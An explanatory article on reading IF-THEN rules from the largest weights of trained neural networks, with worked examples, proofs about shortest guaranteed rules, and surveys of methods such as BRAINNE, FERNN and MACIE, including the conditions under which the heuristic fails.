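# Reading IF-THEN rules from the largest weights of a trained neural network, and when this fails

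## What does it mean to extract IF-THEN rules from a trained network?

Rule extraction means turning a trained neural network into statements that a person can read, usually of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN the answer is X". A neural network is a program made of many small calculating units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights, using many examples with known answers, until the network's outputs are close to those answers. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, but a person can't tell from reading several thousand of them why, for example, the network rejected a loan application.

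Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that comes close to the network's predictions. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016), a review of the field, uses the same definition. The two goals conflict because a set of rules short enough to understand has to leave something out. One of the oldest ways to decide what to leave out is the large-weight heuristic, a shortcut that assumes the inputs or hidden units with the largest weights are the important ones.

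### One unit and its rules

A unit is one node of the network. It multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection that carries it, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold:

net = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn − θ

Here x1 to xn are the signals, w1 to wn the weights and θ the threshold. (Some papers call θ the bias, and some add it instead of subtracting it, which flips its sign.) An activation function then turns the net value into the unit's output, its activation. In the simplest case the activation is 1 if the net value is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the unit is on exactly when its weighted sum exceeds the threshold. The usual training methods follow slopes and need a smooth curve in place of that step. The older literature mostly uses the logistic function, an S-shaped or "sigmoid" curve:

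activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

A net value of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a value of 5 gives 0.993, and a value of −5 gives 0.007.

Craven's example is a step unit with five true-or-false inputs (true counts as 1, false as 0), weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. Suppose x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. They contribute 6 + 4 = 10, which is over the threshold. The input x3 can add 4 or nothing, and x4 has a weight of zero, so the sum stays between 10 and 14 and the unit is on whatever the other two inputs do. That gives a rule:

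IF x1 is true AND x2 is true AND x5 is false THEN the unit is on.

The rule is conjunctive, because all its conditions must hold, and guaranteed, because the inputs it leaves out cannot make it false. Every condition is also necessary. Without the one on x5, for instance, the sum could drop to 6. The unit has two more rules of this type. One requires x1, x2 and x3 to be true, and the other requires x1 and x3 to be true and x5 to be false. Together the three rules cover every case in which the unit is on.

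All three rules require x1, and each also requires two conditions from the same list of three, so a single rule can replace them: IF x1 is true AND at least 2 of {x2 is true, x3 is true, x5 is false} hold THEN the unit is on. The part with the braces is an M-of-N condition, and a rule that applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold is an M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993) pointed out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that this form includes ordinary conjunctive rules, where M equals N, and plain "or" rules, where M equals 1. "At least 5 of these 10" is one M-of-N rule but would take 252 conjunctive rules.

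### A network with a hidden layer

Most networks have hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. An invented example is a network that decides whether to approve a loan based on five facts about the applicant. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2.

| Unit | x1: steady job | x2: owns home | x3: has savings | x4: missed a payment | x5: has guarantor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
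| h1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| h2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The first hidden unit, h1, gives the conjunctive rule IF x1 is true AND x4 is false THEN h1 is on. The second, h2, gives the M-of-N rule IF at least 2 of {x2, x3, x5} are true THEN h2 is on. The output unit receives h1 and h2 with a weight of 10 each and has a threshold of 15, so its rule is IF h1 is on AND h2 is on THEN approve.

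Reading the output unit this way assumes that every unit has an activation near 1 or near 0, even though activations come from a smooth curve and can take values in between. Towell and Shavlik state this assumption and note that most methods of this kind rely on it. Each connection can then be treated as carrying either its full weight or nothing, so the calculation needs only the weights and the threshold. The assumption does no harm in the loan network, where h1 has an activation of at least 0.993 when its rule holds and at most 0.018 otherwise.

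The assumption also determines which condition a rule needs for each input. Because activations are never negative here, a connection with a positive weight can only push a unit towards on, and one with a negative weight can only push it towards off. A rule for "on" therefore needs "is true" only for inputs with positive weights and "is false" only for inputs with negative weights. According to Craven, this reduces the number of possible conjunctive rules over n inputs from 3^n to 2^n, which for ten inputs is a reduction from 59,049 to 1,024.

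Towell and Shavlik thought it a mild assumption that activations are close to 0 or 1, since one can make the logistic curve steeper until it resembles a step. Craven was less comfortable with it because hidden units in trained networks often have intermediate activations, and in tasks with several classes the answer is usually the most active output, even if that output isn't near 1. For example, if h1 had an activation of 0.6 and h2 of 0.8, rounding both up to 1 would give the output unit a sum of 20, and it would approve the loan. The real sum is 6 + 8 = 14, which is below the threshold, so the network refuses the loan.

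### Chaining rules from inputs to outputs

Rules about h1 and h2 mean nothing to a loan officer. The last step is to replace each hidden unit in the output rule by the conditions that switch it on:

IF x1 is true AND x4 is false AND at least 2 of {x2 is true, x3 is true, x5 is true} hold THEN approve.

Written out as conjunctive rules, this becomes three rules of four conditions each.

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, applied the same substitution to a trained network. They generated 1,000 records of people with attributes such as salary, commission and age, and labelled each person Group A or Group B by a known formula so that they could check the result. After training, they removed connections as long as accuracy stayed above 90%, which left 17 of the original 386. They then clustered the activations that occurred in the data for the three remaining hidden units, instead of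 forcing each unit to be on or off. They found three levels for one unit, two for another and three for the last, which gave 18 combinations, few enough to tabulate.

Three lines of that table combined into one rule that put a person in Group A if the second hidden unit was at level 0 and the third at level −1, whatever the level of the first. The second unit was at 0 for people under 40 with a salary below 100,000, and the third was at −1 for people who earned no commission, among other cases. Substituting these conditions gave the rule IF salary is below 100,000 AND age is below 40 AND commission is zero THEN Group A. Another substitution gave a rule that required an age both under 40 and over 60, so the researchers dropped it. The four remaining rules were equivalent to the formula behind the data. This is about the best result the approach can produce, and it came from a small problem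 with a known answer and a network cut down for the purpose.

### Looking inside or asking from outside

Lu and colleagues extracted rules by looking inside the network, as in the loan example. A decompositional method extracts rules for each unit from its weights and then chains them together. A pedagogical method ignores the network's internals, feeds it inputs, records its outputs and learns rules from those pairs. Craven's program, Trepan, is pedagogical. It grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests, and where training examples are scarce, it generates new inputs and has the network classify them. *Bern2Edge*, an August 2026 paper on compiling networks for small devices, still sorts earlier work under these two headings. Its own method reads rules from the shape of the activation functions. Some methods fall between decompositional and pedagogical because they examine the units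 but write rules directly from inputs to outputs.

The large-weight heuristic is a decompositional method, because it reads the network's weights. Pedagogical methods, which use only the network's inputs and outputs, have practical advantages. Hailesilassie notes that the number of hidden layers does not affect them, and Trepan also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. But their rules describe only which answers the network gives, not how it arrives at them. Decompositional rules describe how, but only if the on/off assumption holds and each hidden unit stands for something a person could name. Craven also doubted the second condition, because trained networks often spread one concept over many hidden units and use each unit for several concepts. A correct rule for a single unit may then explain very little.

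### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two ways to score a set of rules, and it is easy to mix them up. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote them side by side. Let R(x) be the rules' answer for a case x, N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the true one:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the network agree, and accuracy is the share that the rules get right. If a network is right on 60 cases out of 100, rules that copy it on every case have a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of only 60%. Rules that are right on all 100 cases would agree with the network on only those 60, so despite their perfect accuracy they would have a fidelity of 60% and describe the network poorly.

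Real results show the same split on a smaller scale. Towell and Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules from networks that recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 98% of the time when the network was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. The task has only two answers, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong network. On the network's mistakes, they therefore had 10% fidelity and 90% accuracy. The networks made few mistakes on the training data, so these two percentages come from few cases.

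Zhou showed that the conflict between accuracy and fidelity is unavoidable. When the network gets a test case wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they repeat the error and fidelity if they correct it. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. Lal and Mithal (2022) report this in *NN2Rules* for a decompositional method whose rules match the network on every input. Their result is also evidence against the claim in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That may be true of the early methods the paper lists, but not of extraction after training in general.

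Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts rules in a logic-programming language, reports 96.3% accuracy for a network and 94% for its rules, and takes this closeness as a sign of high fidelity. But with those accuracies, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 90.3% of cases, if their errors never overlapped, to 97.7%, if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Rules can even become more accurate as they diverge from the network. In *NeuroRule* (2026), a different system from the 1995 one of the same name, rules evolved to imitate a network were mostly a little less accurate than the network on data like the training set and more accurate on data unlike it.

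According to Zhou, only accuracy matters when a network is used as a tool for finding good rules, and only fidelity matters when the aim is to explain how a given network works. Anyone who reads weights to understand a network has the second aim, so for them a rule that is true of the world but not of the network is an error.

### Where the field came from

The first motive for extracting rules came from expert systems, programs that reason from rules obtained from human specialists. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, called getting those rules from the expert and debugging them the most expensive part of the work, and proposed training a network on examples instead. In one demonstration, a network took about a minute of computing to learn to diagnose faults in an imaginary lemonade factory from eight unreliable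 gauges. It scored around 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. Gallant's system, MACIE, justified its conclusions to the user with IF-THEN rules, which Gallant remarked was odd because the system contained no such rules.

By the mid-1990s, researchers had a second reason to extract rules, because companies with large databases wanted to know what was in them. Lu and colleagues argued that explicit rules let people check what a network had learned, and that a database program could use them directly to look up matching records. They also hoped to get shorter rules than established methods produced. On the problem described above, a standard decision-tree program produced 18 rules, while their method produced four and a default.

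El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found 81 distinct methods. They date the first to 1988, though a 1987 paper by Gallant already describes a system that gives rules as justifications. Their tables of methods cite 87 papers: two from 1988, 38 from the 1990s, 23 from 2000 to 2009, 19 from 2010 to 2019 and five from 2020 and 2021. They suggest that the decline after the 1990s followed a general loss of interest in neural networks. Work revived late in the 2010s, and 16 of that decade's 19 papers appeared from 2016 on, when deep learning had made the opacity of networks a pressing problem again. Most of the methods date from before this revival and were built for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

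## Why should the inputs with the largest weights matter most?

Sestito and Dillon, who began work on the rule-extraction method BRAINNE in 1989, argued that the weights show how much each input contributes to each output, so the input with the largest weight to an output contributes most to it. A conjunctive rule for that output then lists the inputs that contribute. *Improvements in supervised BRAINNE* (Dillon, Hossain and colleagues, 1998) recounts this argument from a 1994 book.

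Sestito and Dillon had in mind a network without hidden units that learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection whenever the units at both ends are active together. A large weight there is a sign that the input and the output often occurred together. Dillon and colleagues also apply the premise to a Kohonen layer, which sorts unlabelled examples into clusters, but weights mean something different there. A weight near zero gives the condition "is false", because the input is usually absent from that cluster's examples, whereas an input with a weight of zero in an ordinary unit gives no condition. The heuristic therefore needs an argument that fits the type of network, and the best argument is for ordinary units like those in the loan example.

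### What a weight does to the sum

Suppose a unit has four true-or-false inputs, x1 to x4, with weights of 6, 4, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 7. Switching x1 from false to true raises the weighted sum by 6, whatever the other inputs are, because the unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Switching x3 to true raises the sum by 1, and switching x4 to true lowers it by 1. When inputs are 0 or 1, ranking them by the magnitude of their weights therefore ranks them by how much each can change the sum.

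An input can move the sum a long way without changing the answer, though, so the threshold matters too. For this unit, the four combinations of x1 and x2 settle every case:

| x1 | x2 | Sum from x1 and x2 | Lowest total (x3 false, x4 true) | Highest total (x3 true, x4 false) | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 10 | 9 | 11 | on |
| true | false | 6 | 5 | 7 | off |
| false | true | 4 | 3 | 5 | off |
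| false | false | 0 | −1 | 1 | off |

The rule IF x1 is true AND x2 is true THEN the unit is on describes this unit completely. The two small weights can shift the sum by 1 in either direction, which is never enough to move it across the threshold. The closest total is 7, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the unit stays off. Any threshold of at least 7 and below 9 would give the same rule.

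Larger weights also decide the answer at least as often as smaller ones. Each input of this unit faces eight possible settings of the other three. Switching x1 changes the answer in four of the eight, and so does switching x2, while switching x3 or x4 never does. The ordering holds for any unit of this type. Take two inputs with positive weights and hold all the others fixed. If the unit is on when only the one with the smaller weight is true, it is also on when only the one with the larger weight is true, because the sum is higher. Counted over all settings, the input with the smaller weight can't decide more cases. (For negative weights, exchange true and false.)

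However, the magnitudes only rank the inputs by influence. Here x1 and x2 are equally decisive despite weights of 6 and 4, and x3 has no influence despite a weight of 1.

### The shortest guaranteed rule

The ranking also leads directly to a rule. Let P be the sum of a unit's positive weights. This is the highest sum the unit can reach, with every positive-weight input true and every negative-weight input false. Call these the favourable values. A rule fixes some inputs at their favourable values and leaves the rest free. In the worst case, every free input takes its unfavourable value, and each one costs the unit exactly the magnitude of its weight. An input with a weight of 4 that turns false takes away 4, and an input with a weight of −4 that turns true also takes away 4. So:

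worst-case sum = P − (total magnitude of the free inputs' weights)

The rule is guaranteed if this worst case still exceeds the threshold θ, which means:

total magnitude of the free inputs' weights < P − θ

P − θ is the unit's slack, which is how far its input can fall from the best case before the unit switches off. As with the earlier rules, only favourable conditions are worth including.

Fixing the inputs with the largest magnitudes is always a best choice, as an exchange argument shows. If a guaranteed rule fixes an input with a magnitude of 1 and leaves one with a magnitude of 4 free, swapping them keeps the rule the same length and lowers the total magnitude of the free inputs by 3, so the rule is still guaranteed. Repeating such swaps until no free input has a larger magnitude than a fixed one turns any guaranteed rule with k conditions into a guaranteed rule on the k largest magnitudes.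 We can therefore find a shortest rule by fixing inputs in descending order of magnitude and stopping as soon as the remaining magnitudes add up to less than the slack.

In the example, P is 11, the slack is 4, and the magnitudes add up to 12. Fixing x1 leaves 6, which is more than the slack. Fixing x2 as well leaves 2, so the search stops at two conditions. For the five-input unit from Craven, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9, P is 14 and the slack is 5. Fixing the 6 and two of the three weights of magnitude 4 leaves 4, which gives the three conditions found before. Because those three weights are tied, any two of them could be fixed.

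Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, gave a proof of this type for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold as a single unit does. They noted that the task resembles the knapsack problem of picking items to reach a target at the lowest total price, which has no known fast general method. The task is easy here only because each condition adds exactly one item to the rule. If some facts were harder to check than others, the top of the ranking might no longer give the rule that is easiest to check.

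This ranking also makes explanations quick to find. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) applies it to classifiers that can decline to answer when a case is too close to call. When the classifier did answer, the program took 23 milliseconds on average to find a shortest explanation for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 3 or 8. An earlier method, which solved a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and did not guarantee the shortest explanation, took 68 seconds.

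Ranking weights by magnitude also helps extract M-of-N rules. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer match a unit's weights against templates, which are weight patterns that each correspond to one logical expression. They build the M-of-N templates worth checking from the weights with the largest magnitudes.

### Explaining a single case

These recent proofs are about explaining one decision at a time, which changes the ranking slightly. A rule that explains a particular case may use only conditions that are true of it, and some of those conditions may count against the answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, therefore score each input separately for each case. When the unit is on, a true input's score is its weight, and a false input's score is minus its weight.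 The inputs with the highest scores give a shortest rule. An input with a large weight but a negative score pushes towards the opposite answer, so it is left out of the explanation.

Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the person likes. It predicts "young" for a listener who likes the first and third stations and dislikes the other two. With nothing fixed, the worst-case sum falls 12.26 short of the threshold. Fixing the answer for the first, second, third or fourth station would raise the sum by 6.43, 5.90, 0 or 2.49 respectively. The two largest gains add up to 12.33, which is just enough, so the rule is IF the listener likes the first station AND dislikes the second THEN young. Fixing the third answer adds nothing because liking that station is evidence of an older listener.

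### When "almost always" is enough

Guaranteed rules can be very long, because they must hold even when all the free inputs are unfavourable. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A unit has 1,000 inputs, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1, and it is on when the sum reaches 1,250. A guaranteed rule needs 251 conditions: the large input and any 250 of the small ones. But if each small input is independently true with probability 1/2, about 500 of them will be true, and a rule with only the large input is correct with a probability above 0.999999. It fails only if fewer than 250 of the 999 small inputs are true, which is nearly 16 standard deviations below the average.

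Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that the ranking is also right for rules of this type, if every free input is independently true half the time. For any number of conditions k, the k inputs with the highest scores give the rule most likely to hold. Their example is a unit with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, which is on when the weights of its true inputs add up to at least 5. In the case they explain, x1, x4 and x5 are true. With no conditions, the unit is on a quarter of the time. The condition "x1 is true" raises this to half, adding "x3 is false" raises it to 7/8, and adding "x4 is true" makes it certain. The next-best pair of conditions, on x1 and x4, gives 5/8.

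This is perhaps a better defence of how people use the heuristic than the result about guaranteed rules, since someone who keeps only a few large weights usually wants a rule that mostly works. But the argument depends on treating the inputs as coin tosses. The paper notes that it fails when inputs are true with different probabilities, and leaves that case open. A condition on an input that is nearly always true adds little to a rule, however large the input's weight.

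The same example helps to decide how small a weight must be before one can ignore it. When Towell and Shavlik counted the conditions in trained networks, they left out weights more than two orders of magnitude smaller than the unit's threshold because these "have little effect". They also wrote that the errors of extracted rules generally come from the cumulative effect of low-weight connections. Both statements can be true, because weights that have little effect individually can have a large effect together. In the unit with 1,000 inputs, each small weight is less than a hundredth of the threshold, so this cut-off would remove all 999 of them. Their total is 999, which exceeds the slack of 749, so a rule that omits them is no longer guaranteed to hold.

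### Other rules for the same unit

A shortest rule need not cover everything the unit does. If the threshold of the four-input unit were 6.5 instead of 7, the slack would be 4.5, and IF x1 AND x2 would still be its only shortest guaranteed rule. But a total of 7 would now be enough, so the unit would also be on when x1 and x3 are true and the other two inputs are false. Another guaranteed rule covers that case:

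IF x1 is true AND x3 is true AND x4 is false THEN the unit is on.

This rule omits x2, which has the second-largest weight, and requires both of the inputs that never mattered before. Both versions of the unit have the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights alone that the short rule is complete in one version and misses one of the five "on" cases in the other.

A shortest rule is also usually not the only valid one. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed the guaranteed rules for 94,174 individual cases from 37 datasets, counting only rules from which no condition could be removed. The number of rules per case ranged from one to a million, the limit at which they stopped, and averaged about 29,000. Most of these may not be shortest rules, but each is sufficient for the same decision. An input missing from the shortest rule may still appear in thousands of others.

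### What the derivation assumes

The result about shortest guaranteed rules is exact, but only under four assumptions:

- Every input is 0 or 1, so that all weights are on the same scale. For an input that can take other values, the weight alone doesn't show how far the input can move the sum. Marques-Silva and colleagues rank such inputs by the weight multiplied by the distance between the input's actual value and its worst possible value. An income in dollars with a weight of 0.001 can then easily outrank a yes-or-no input with a weight of 6.
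- The unit is either on or off. If the unit with weights of 6, 4, 1 and −1 had a logistic activation, its output would be 0.5 in the tightest "off" case and 0.88 in the weakest "on" case, so the rule would describe it only roughly.
- All inputs are free to vary, in any combination. The worst case may be one that never occurs. If x2 were true whenever x1 was, for example, IF x1 would be enough.
- There is only one layer of weights between the inputs and the answer.

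The second assumption also limits what the ranking can be used for. For cases in which the classifier abstains, Fernandes and Rocha needed rules that keep the sum between two limits. Fixing an input raises the lowest possible sum and lowers the highest, but the input that raises the lowest sum most may lower the highest only a little. No single ranking works, so they had to use integer programming, a general search method that can be slow in the worst case, though it was fast on their data. A rule for when a hidden unit has an intermediate activation would have the same problem.

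The one-layer assumption matters most for networks with hidden units, because the shortest rules for each unit may not combine into a shortest rule for the network. Suppose that one hidden unit is on when x1 is true and x2 is true, that another is on when x1 is true and x2 is false, and that the output is on when either hidden unit is. The shortest rule for each hidden unit has two conditions, so the combined rules for the output also have two, but one condition is enough because the output is on whenever x1 is true.

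Finding a shortest rule is also much harder for a whole network than for a single unit. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than NP-complete problems, which are themselves thought to have no fast general solution. Even checking whether a proposed rule is guaranteed is hard for a whole network, while for a single unit it takes one addition of weights. Decision trees, which many people regard as the most readable models, fall in between because checking a rule is easy but finding a shortest one is NP-complete.

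## How are weight sizes turned into IF-THEN rules?

Methods that read rules from weights either rank inputs or search for combinations of them. Ranking methods order the inputs by importance and put every input above a cut-off into a rule. Search methods also use the unit's threshold, looking for combinations of inputs whose weights add up to enough to switch the unit on. Ranking is fast but doesn't check that the rule holds. Search does check this and can find all of a unit's rules instead of only a shortest one, but the computation it needs grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

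### Ranking with one layer of weights

BRAINNE (Building Representations for AI using Neural Networks) is a ranking method that grew out of the single-layer networks described earlier, which give one conjunctive rule per output. Sestito and Dillon arranged these rules in a hierarchy by taking the rule with the fewest conditions and replacing those conditions with its conclusion wherever they occur in other rules. For example, given the rules IF feathers AND beak THEN bird, and IF feathers AND beak AND webbed feet THEN duck, the second becomes IF bird AND webbed feet THEN duck.

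According to Dillon and colleagues, this version had two serious limitations. A single layer cannot model complicated, nonlinear relationships, and it gives only one conjunctive rule per output, although many classes have alternative definitions. If every member of a class has either a and b, or c and d, training gives all four inputs strong weights, and the weights don't show which inputs belong together. A rule built from the top four inputs would require all four, so most members of the class would not satisfy it.

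A later version therefore puts a Kohonen layer in front. Because this layer clusters examples without using their classes, those with a and b tend to end up in one cluster and those with c and d in another, and each cluster gets its own rule. To write the rule for a node of the layer, BRAINNE finds the largest weight and keeps every input whose weight is within a set limit of it. The limit allows for noise in real data, which can give equally relevant inputs slightly different weights. Inputs with weights close to zero get the condition "is false", and BRAINNE ignores the inputs in between. For example, if x1 to x4 have weights of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05, and the limit is 0.1 at both ends, the rule is IF x1 is true AND x2 is true AND x4 is false. If even the largest weight is small, no input counts as a contributor.

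Nodes with the same conditions form a cluster. If too many nodes don't belong to a cluster, the user resizes the layer and retrains it. A second layer, trained on the known classes, then connects clusters to classes. All clusters with a positive weight to the same class become alternatives joined by OR.

Dillon and colleagues tried this on the seven-segment digits of a digital display. They put 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 into one class and gave each of the other four digits its own class. The Kohonen layer produced 17 clusters, which the hierarchy reduced to six rules. Two of these rules described the mixed class. One required the top, middle, bottom and upper-right segments to be lit, and the other required the top, middle, bottom, upper-left and lower-right segments. Together, they pick out exactly the six digits. The method can evidently separate alternative definitions of a class, but the training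 set contained all ten possible examples, so the test did not measure how well the rules work on new cases.

### Comparing patterns of weights

In a network with a hidden layer, inputs can't be ranked by a single weight each, because every input has a separate weight to each hidden unit and none directly to the output. An input with a large weight to a hidden unit may raise the output, lower it or have no effect, depending on the weights in the next layer.

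BRAINNE's multilayer version deals with this by feeding the network the right answers as extra inputs. A network with five inputs and three classes gets eight inputs, and in each training example the extra input for the correct class is 1. Training uses backpropagation, the standard method for networks with hidden layers, which passes the error at the output back through the layers to adjust the weights. The network can learn to rely on the extra inputs, so their weights show which hidden units respond to which class. An ordinary input with similar weights pushes the hidden units in the same directions, and BRAINNE takes that as a sign that it belongs with the class. It measures the similarity between an input a and a class b by adding up squared differences over all hidden units j:

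SSE = Σ (weight from b to j − weight from a to j)²

The smaller the result, the closer the association. An invented example with three hidden units shows why the pattern matters more than the size:

| Input | Weight to h1 | Weight to h2 | Weight to h3 | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input for the class | 5 | −4 | 0 | – |
| x1 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 64 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
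| x4 | 10 | −8 | 0 | 41 |

The weight magnitudes add up to 9 for both x1 and x2, so a ranking by size could not separate them. But x2 pushes h2 in the opposite direction from the class input, and its SSE is 32 times that of x1. A weakness of the measure is that weights also count against an input when they are larger than those of the class input. In the last two rows, x4 pushes every hidden unit in the same direction as the class input but twice as hard, and it scores no better than x3, which has no influence at all.

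BRAINNE scores each input by multiplying the SSE by a measure of irrelevance, and the inputs with low scores go into the rule. The measure is the weight from the input to a class in a separate single-layer network, trained with Hebb's rule on the original inputs with true and false swapped. This weight grows with each example of the class in which the input was originally false. If the weights start at zero, an input that is true in every example of the class ends up with a weight of zero, and one that is often false gets a large weight.

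Because the score is a product, it is zero if either factor is zero. If an input is true in every example of every class, its irrelevance weight is always zero, so it enters every rule regardless of its SSE. Such a condition does no harm on similar data, but it makes the rules longer and can't help tell the classes apart.

BRAINNE then sorts the scores and looks for a gap where one is two or three times the next. A University of Pretoria thesis, *A Hybrid Heuristic-Exhaustive Search Approach for Rule Extraction*, gives an example with scores of 4.5, 3.9, 0.4 and 0.25 for four inputs. The score of 3.9 is almost ten times 0.4, so the cut-off falls between them and the rule is IF x3 AND x4. (When there is no clear gap, BRAINNE splits the examples of the class and trains again.)

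The thesis found no clear reason for choosing a factor of two or three and suggests that the best cut-off may depend on the problem. A good argument for this is that whether a rule for a unit is guaranteed depends on the total weight of the omitted inputs and on the unit's threshold, as the previous section showed. A gap between two neighbouring scores shows only that the inputs on one side look different from those on the other, and doesn't give the total weight or the threshold.

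### Where the numbers in the rules come from

Weights may show that petal length matters for identifying a flower, but a rule also has to state which lengths qualify. BRAINNE takes the range of qualifying values from the data. It rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and treats the rule as a list of ideal values, with 1 for each measurement in the rule and 0 for each negated one. An example belongs to the rule if the squared differences between its values and the ideal ones add up to no more than a small limit. If the ideal values are 1, 0 and 1, the squared differences for an example with values of 0.8, 0.2 and 1 add up to 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08. BRAINNE raises the limit if the rule would otherwise include too few examples. The lowest and highest values of a measurement among the included examples then become the range for that measurement.

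Dillon and colleagues tested two improvements on the Iris data, a set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. They trained a network with six hidden units on 90 of the flowers. First, they stopped training when the error on another 30 flowers began to rise steadily, because longer training makes a network memorise its examples. Second, they widened the ranges in steps of about 10% and undid any step that caused a misclassification. They tested the rules on the remaining 30 flowers.

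| Version | Training flowers covered by a rule (of 90) | Unseen flowers covered by a rule (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 76 | 21 |
| Early stopping | 77 | 23 |
| Wider ranges | 87 | 29 |

Every version of the rules misclassified three training flowers, so the wider ranges increased coverage without adding training errors. But most of the improvement came from a step that doesn't use the weights. Early stopping, which does change the weights, let the rules cover only two more unseen flowers. The test compared the rules' answers with the true species, not with the network's answers, so it measured coverage and accuracy but not fidelity to the network. Wider ranges can make the rules more useful without making them a better description of the network.

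### Choosing hidden units, or skipping them

BRAINNE needs a modified network and at least one extra round of training. Setiono and Leow's FERNN (Fast Extraction of Rules from Neural Networks) works on an ordinary trained network with one hidden layer. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010) point out in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* that FERNN also doesn't need pruning (the removal of unneeded connections) or the retraining that usually follows it.

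FERNN identifies the relevant hidden units from their activations, not their weights. It splits each unit's range of activations in two at the point with the highest information gain, which is how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose a bank approved 50 of 100 applicants. Without further information, the uncertainty about whether an applicant was approved is 1 bit. If a hidden unit's activation is above 0.7 for 40 applicants, all of them approved, and below 0.7 for the other 60, of whom 10 were approved, the average uncertainty falls to 0.39 bits, a gain of 0.61 bits. If each group were half approvals and half refusals, the gain would be zero, and FERNN would leave the unit out.

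For each hidden unit it has kept, FERNN then treats the inputs with large weights as the relevant ones and uses them to write rules that separate the two ranges of activation. The dividing line between these ranges follows the data and need not lie at 0.5, which avoids one problem with the on/off assumption. A unit with activations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 can still provide a useful distinction. Inputs with small weights are safe to drop only if they can't jointly move the activation across the dividing line.

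Setiono and Leow found that FERNN's decision trees were about as small and accurate as those from a method that prunes and retrains the network. At least on the problems they tested, checking weight magnitudes after ordinary training was a workable substitute for a procedure that takes much more computation. But similar size and accuracy do not show that both methods found the same rules.

GLARE ranks the inputs for each class and writes rules that go directly from inputs to classes, without interpreting the hidden units. Gupta, Park and Lam (1999) introduced it in *Generalized Analytic Rule Extraction for feedforward neural networks*, where they argued that interpreting hidden units produces too many rules for anyone to understand. They also objected to methods that generate and test combinations, because the computation grows exponentially, and to methods that work only with special networks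 or training. They compared GLARE with the networks themselves and with C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees from data, and judged it effective.

Any method that gives each input one rank per class loses information, because it has to compress several paths through the network into one number. One simple method would be to multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output and add up the products. In the loan network from the first section, x1 (a steady job) has a path through h1 with a product of 10 × 10 = 100. The paths from x2 (owns home) have products of 10 and 100, which add up to 110. The totals are 100 each for x3 and x5, and −100 for x4 (missed a payment). Home ownership therefore ranks highest, although the network approves applicants who don't own a home and never approves one without a steady job. The five totals are nearly equal in magnitude, so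 they don't show that only x1 and x4 are indispensable in the real rule.

DEDEC, another method from the 1990s, relies even less on the weights. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, it uses input weights to rank the inputs, then runs an ordinary rule-learning program on groups of cases, using only the top-ranked inputs. A ranking error can therefore exclude a useful input, but the rules themselves come from data.

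### Checking whether the other inputs could change the answer

Search methods replace the visual gap in a ranking with a calculation: could the inputs outside the rule change the answer? Gallant used this test in MACIE, the early system that diagnosed faults in the lemonade factory, to reach conclusions while some inputs were still unknown. In that system, true counts as 1 and false as −1, and the output with the highest sum wins. Gallant illustrated the test with three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three inputs, V1 to V3. Here, the constant is added to the sum:

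| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum if only V2 is known to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 points ahead of G2. The two conclusions have nearly equal weights for the unknown inputs, so V1 and V3 can each change the difference by at most 1. G2 can't catch up, so the system rules it out. This amounts to the rule IF V2 is true THEN not G2. The system can't yet decide between G1 and G3, so it asks the user about V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins, and if it is false, G3 wins, whatever the value of V1.

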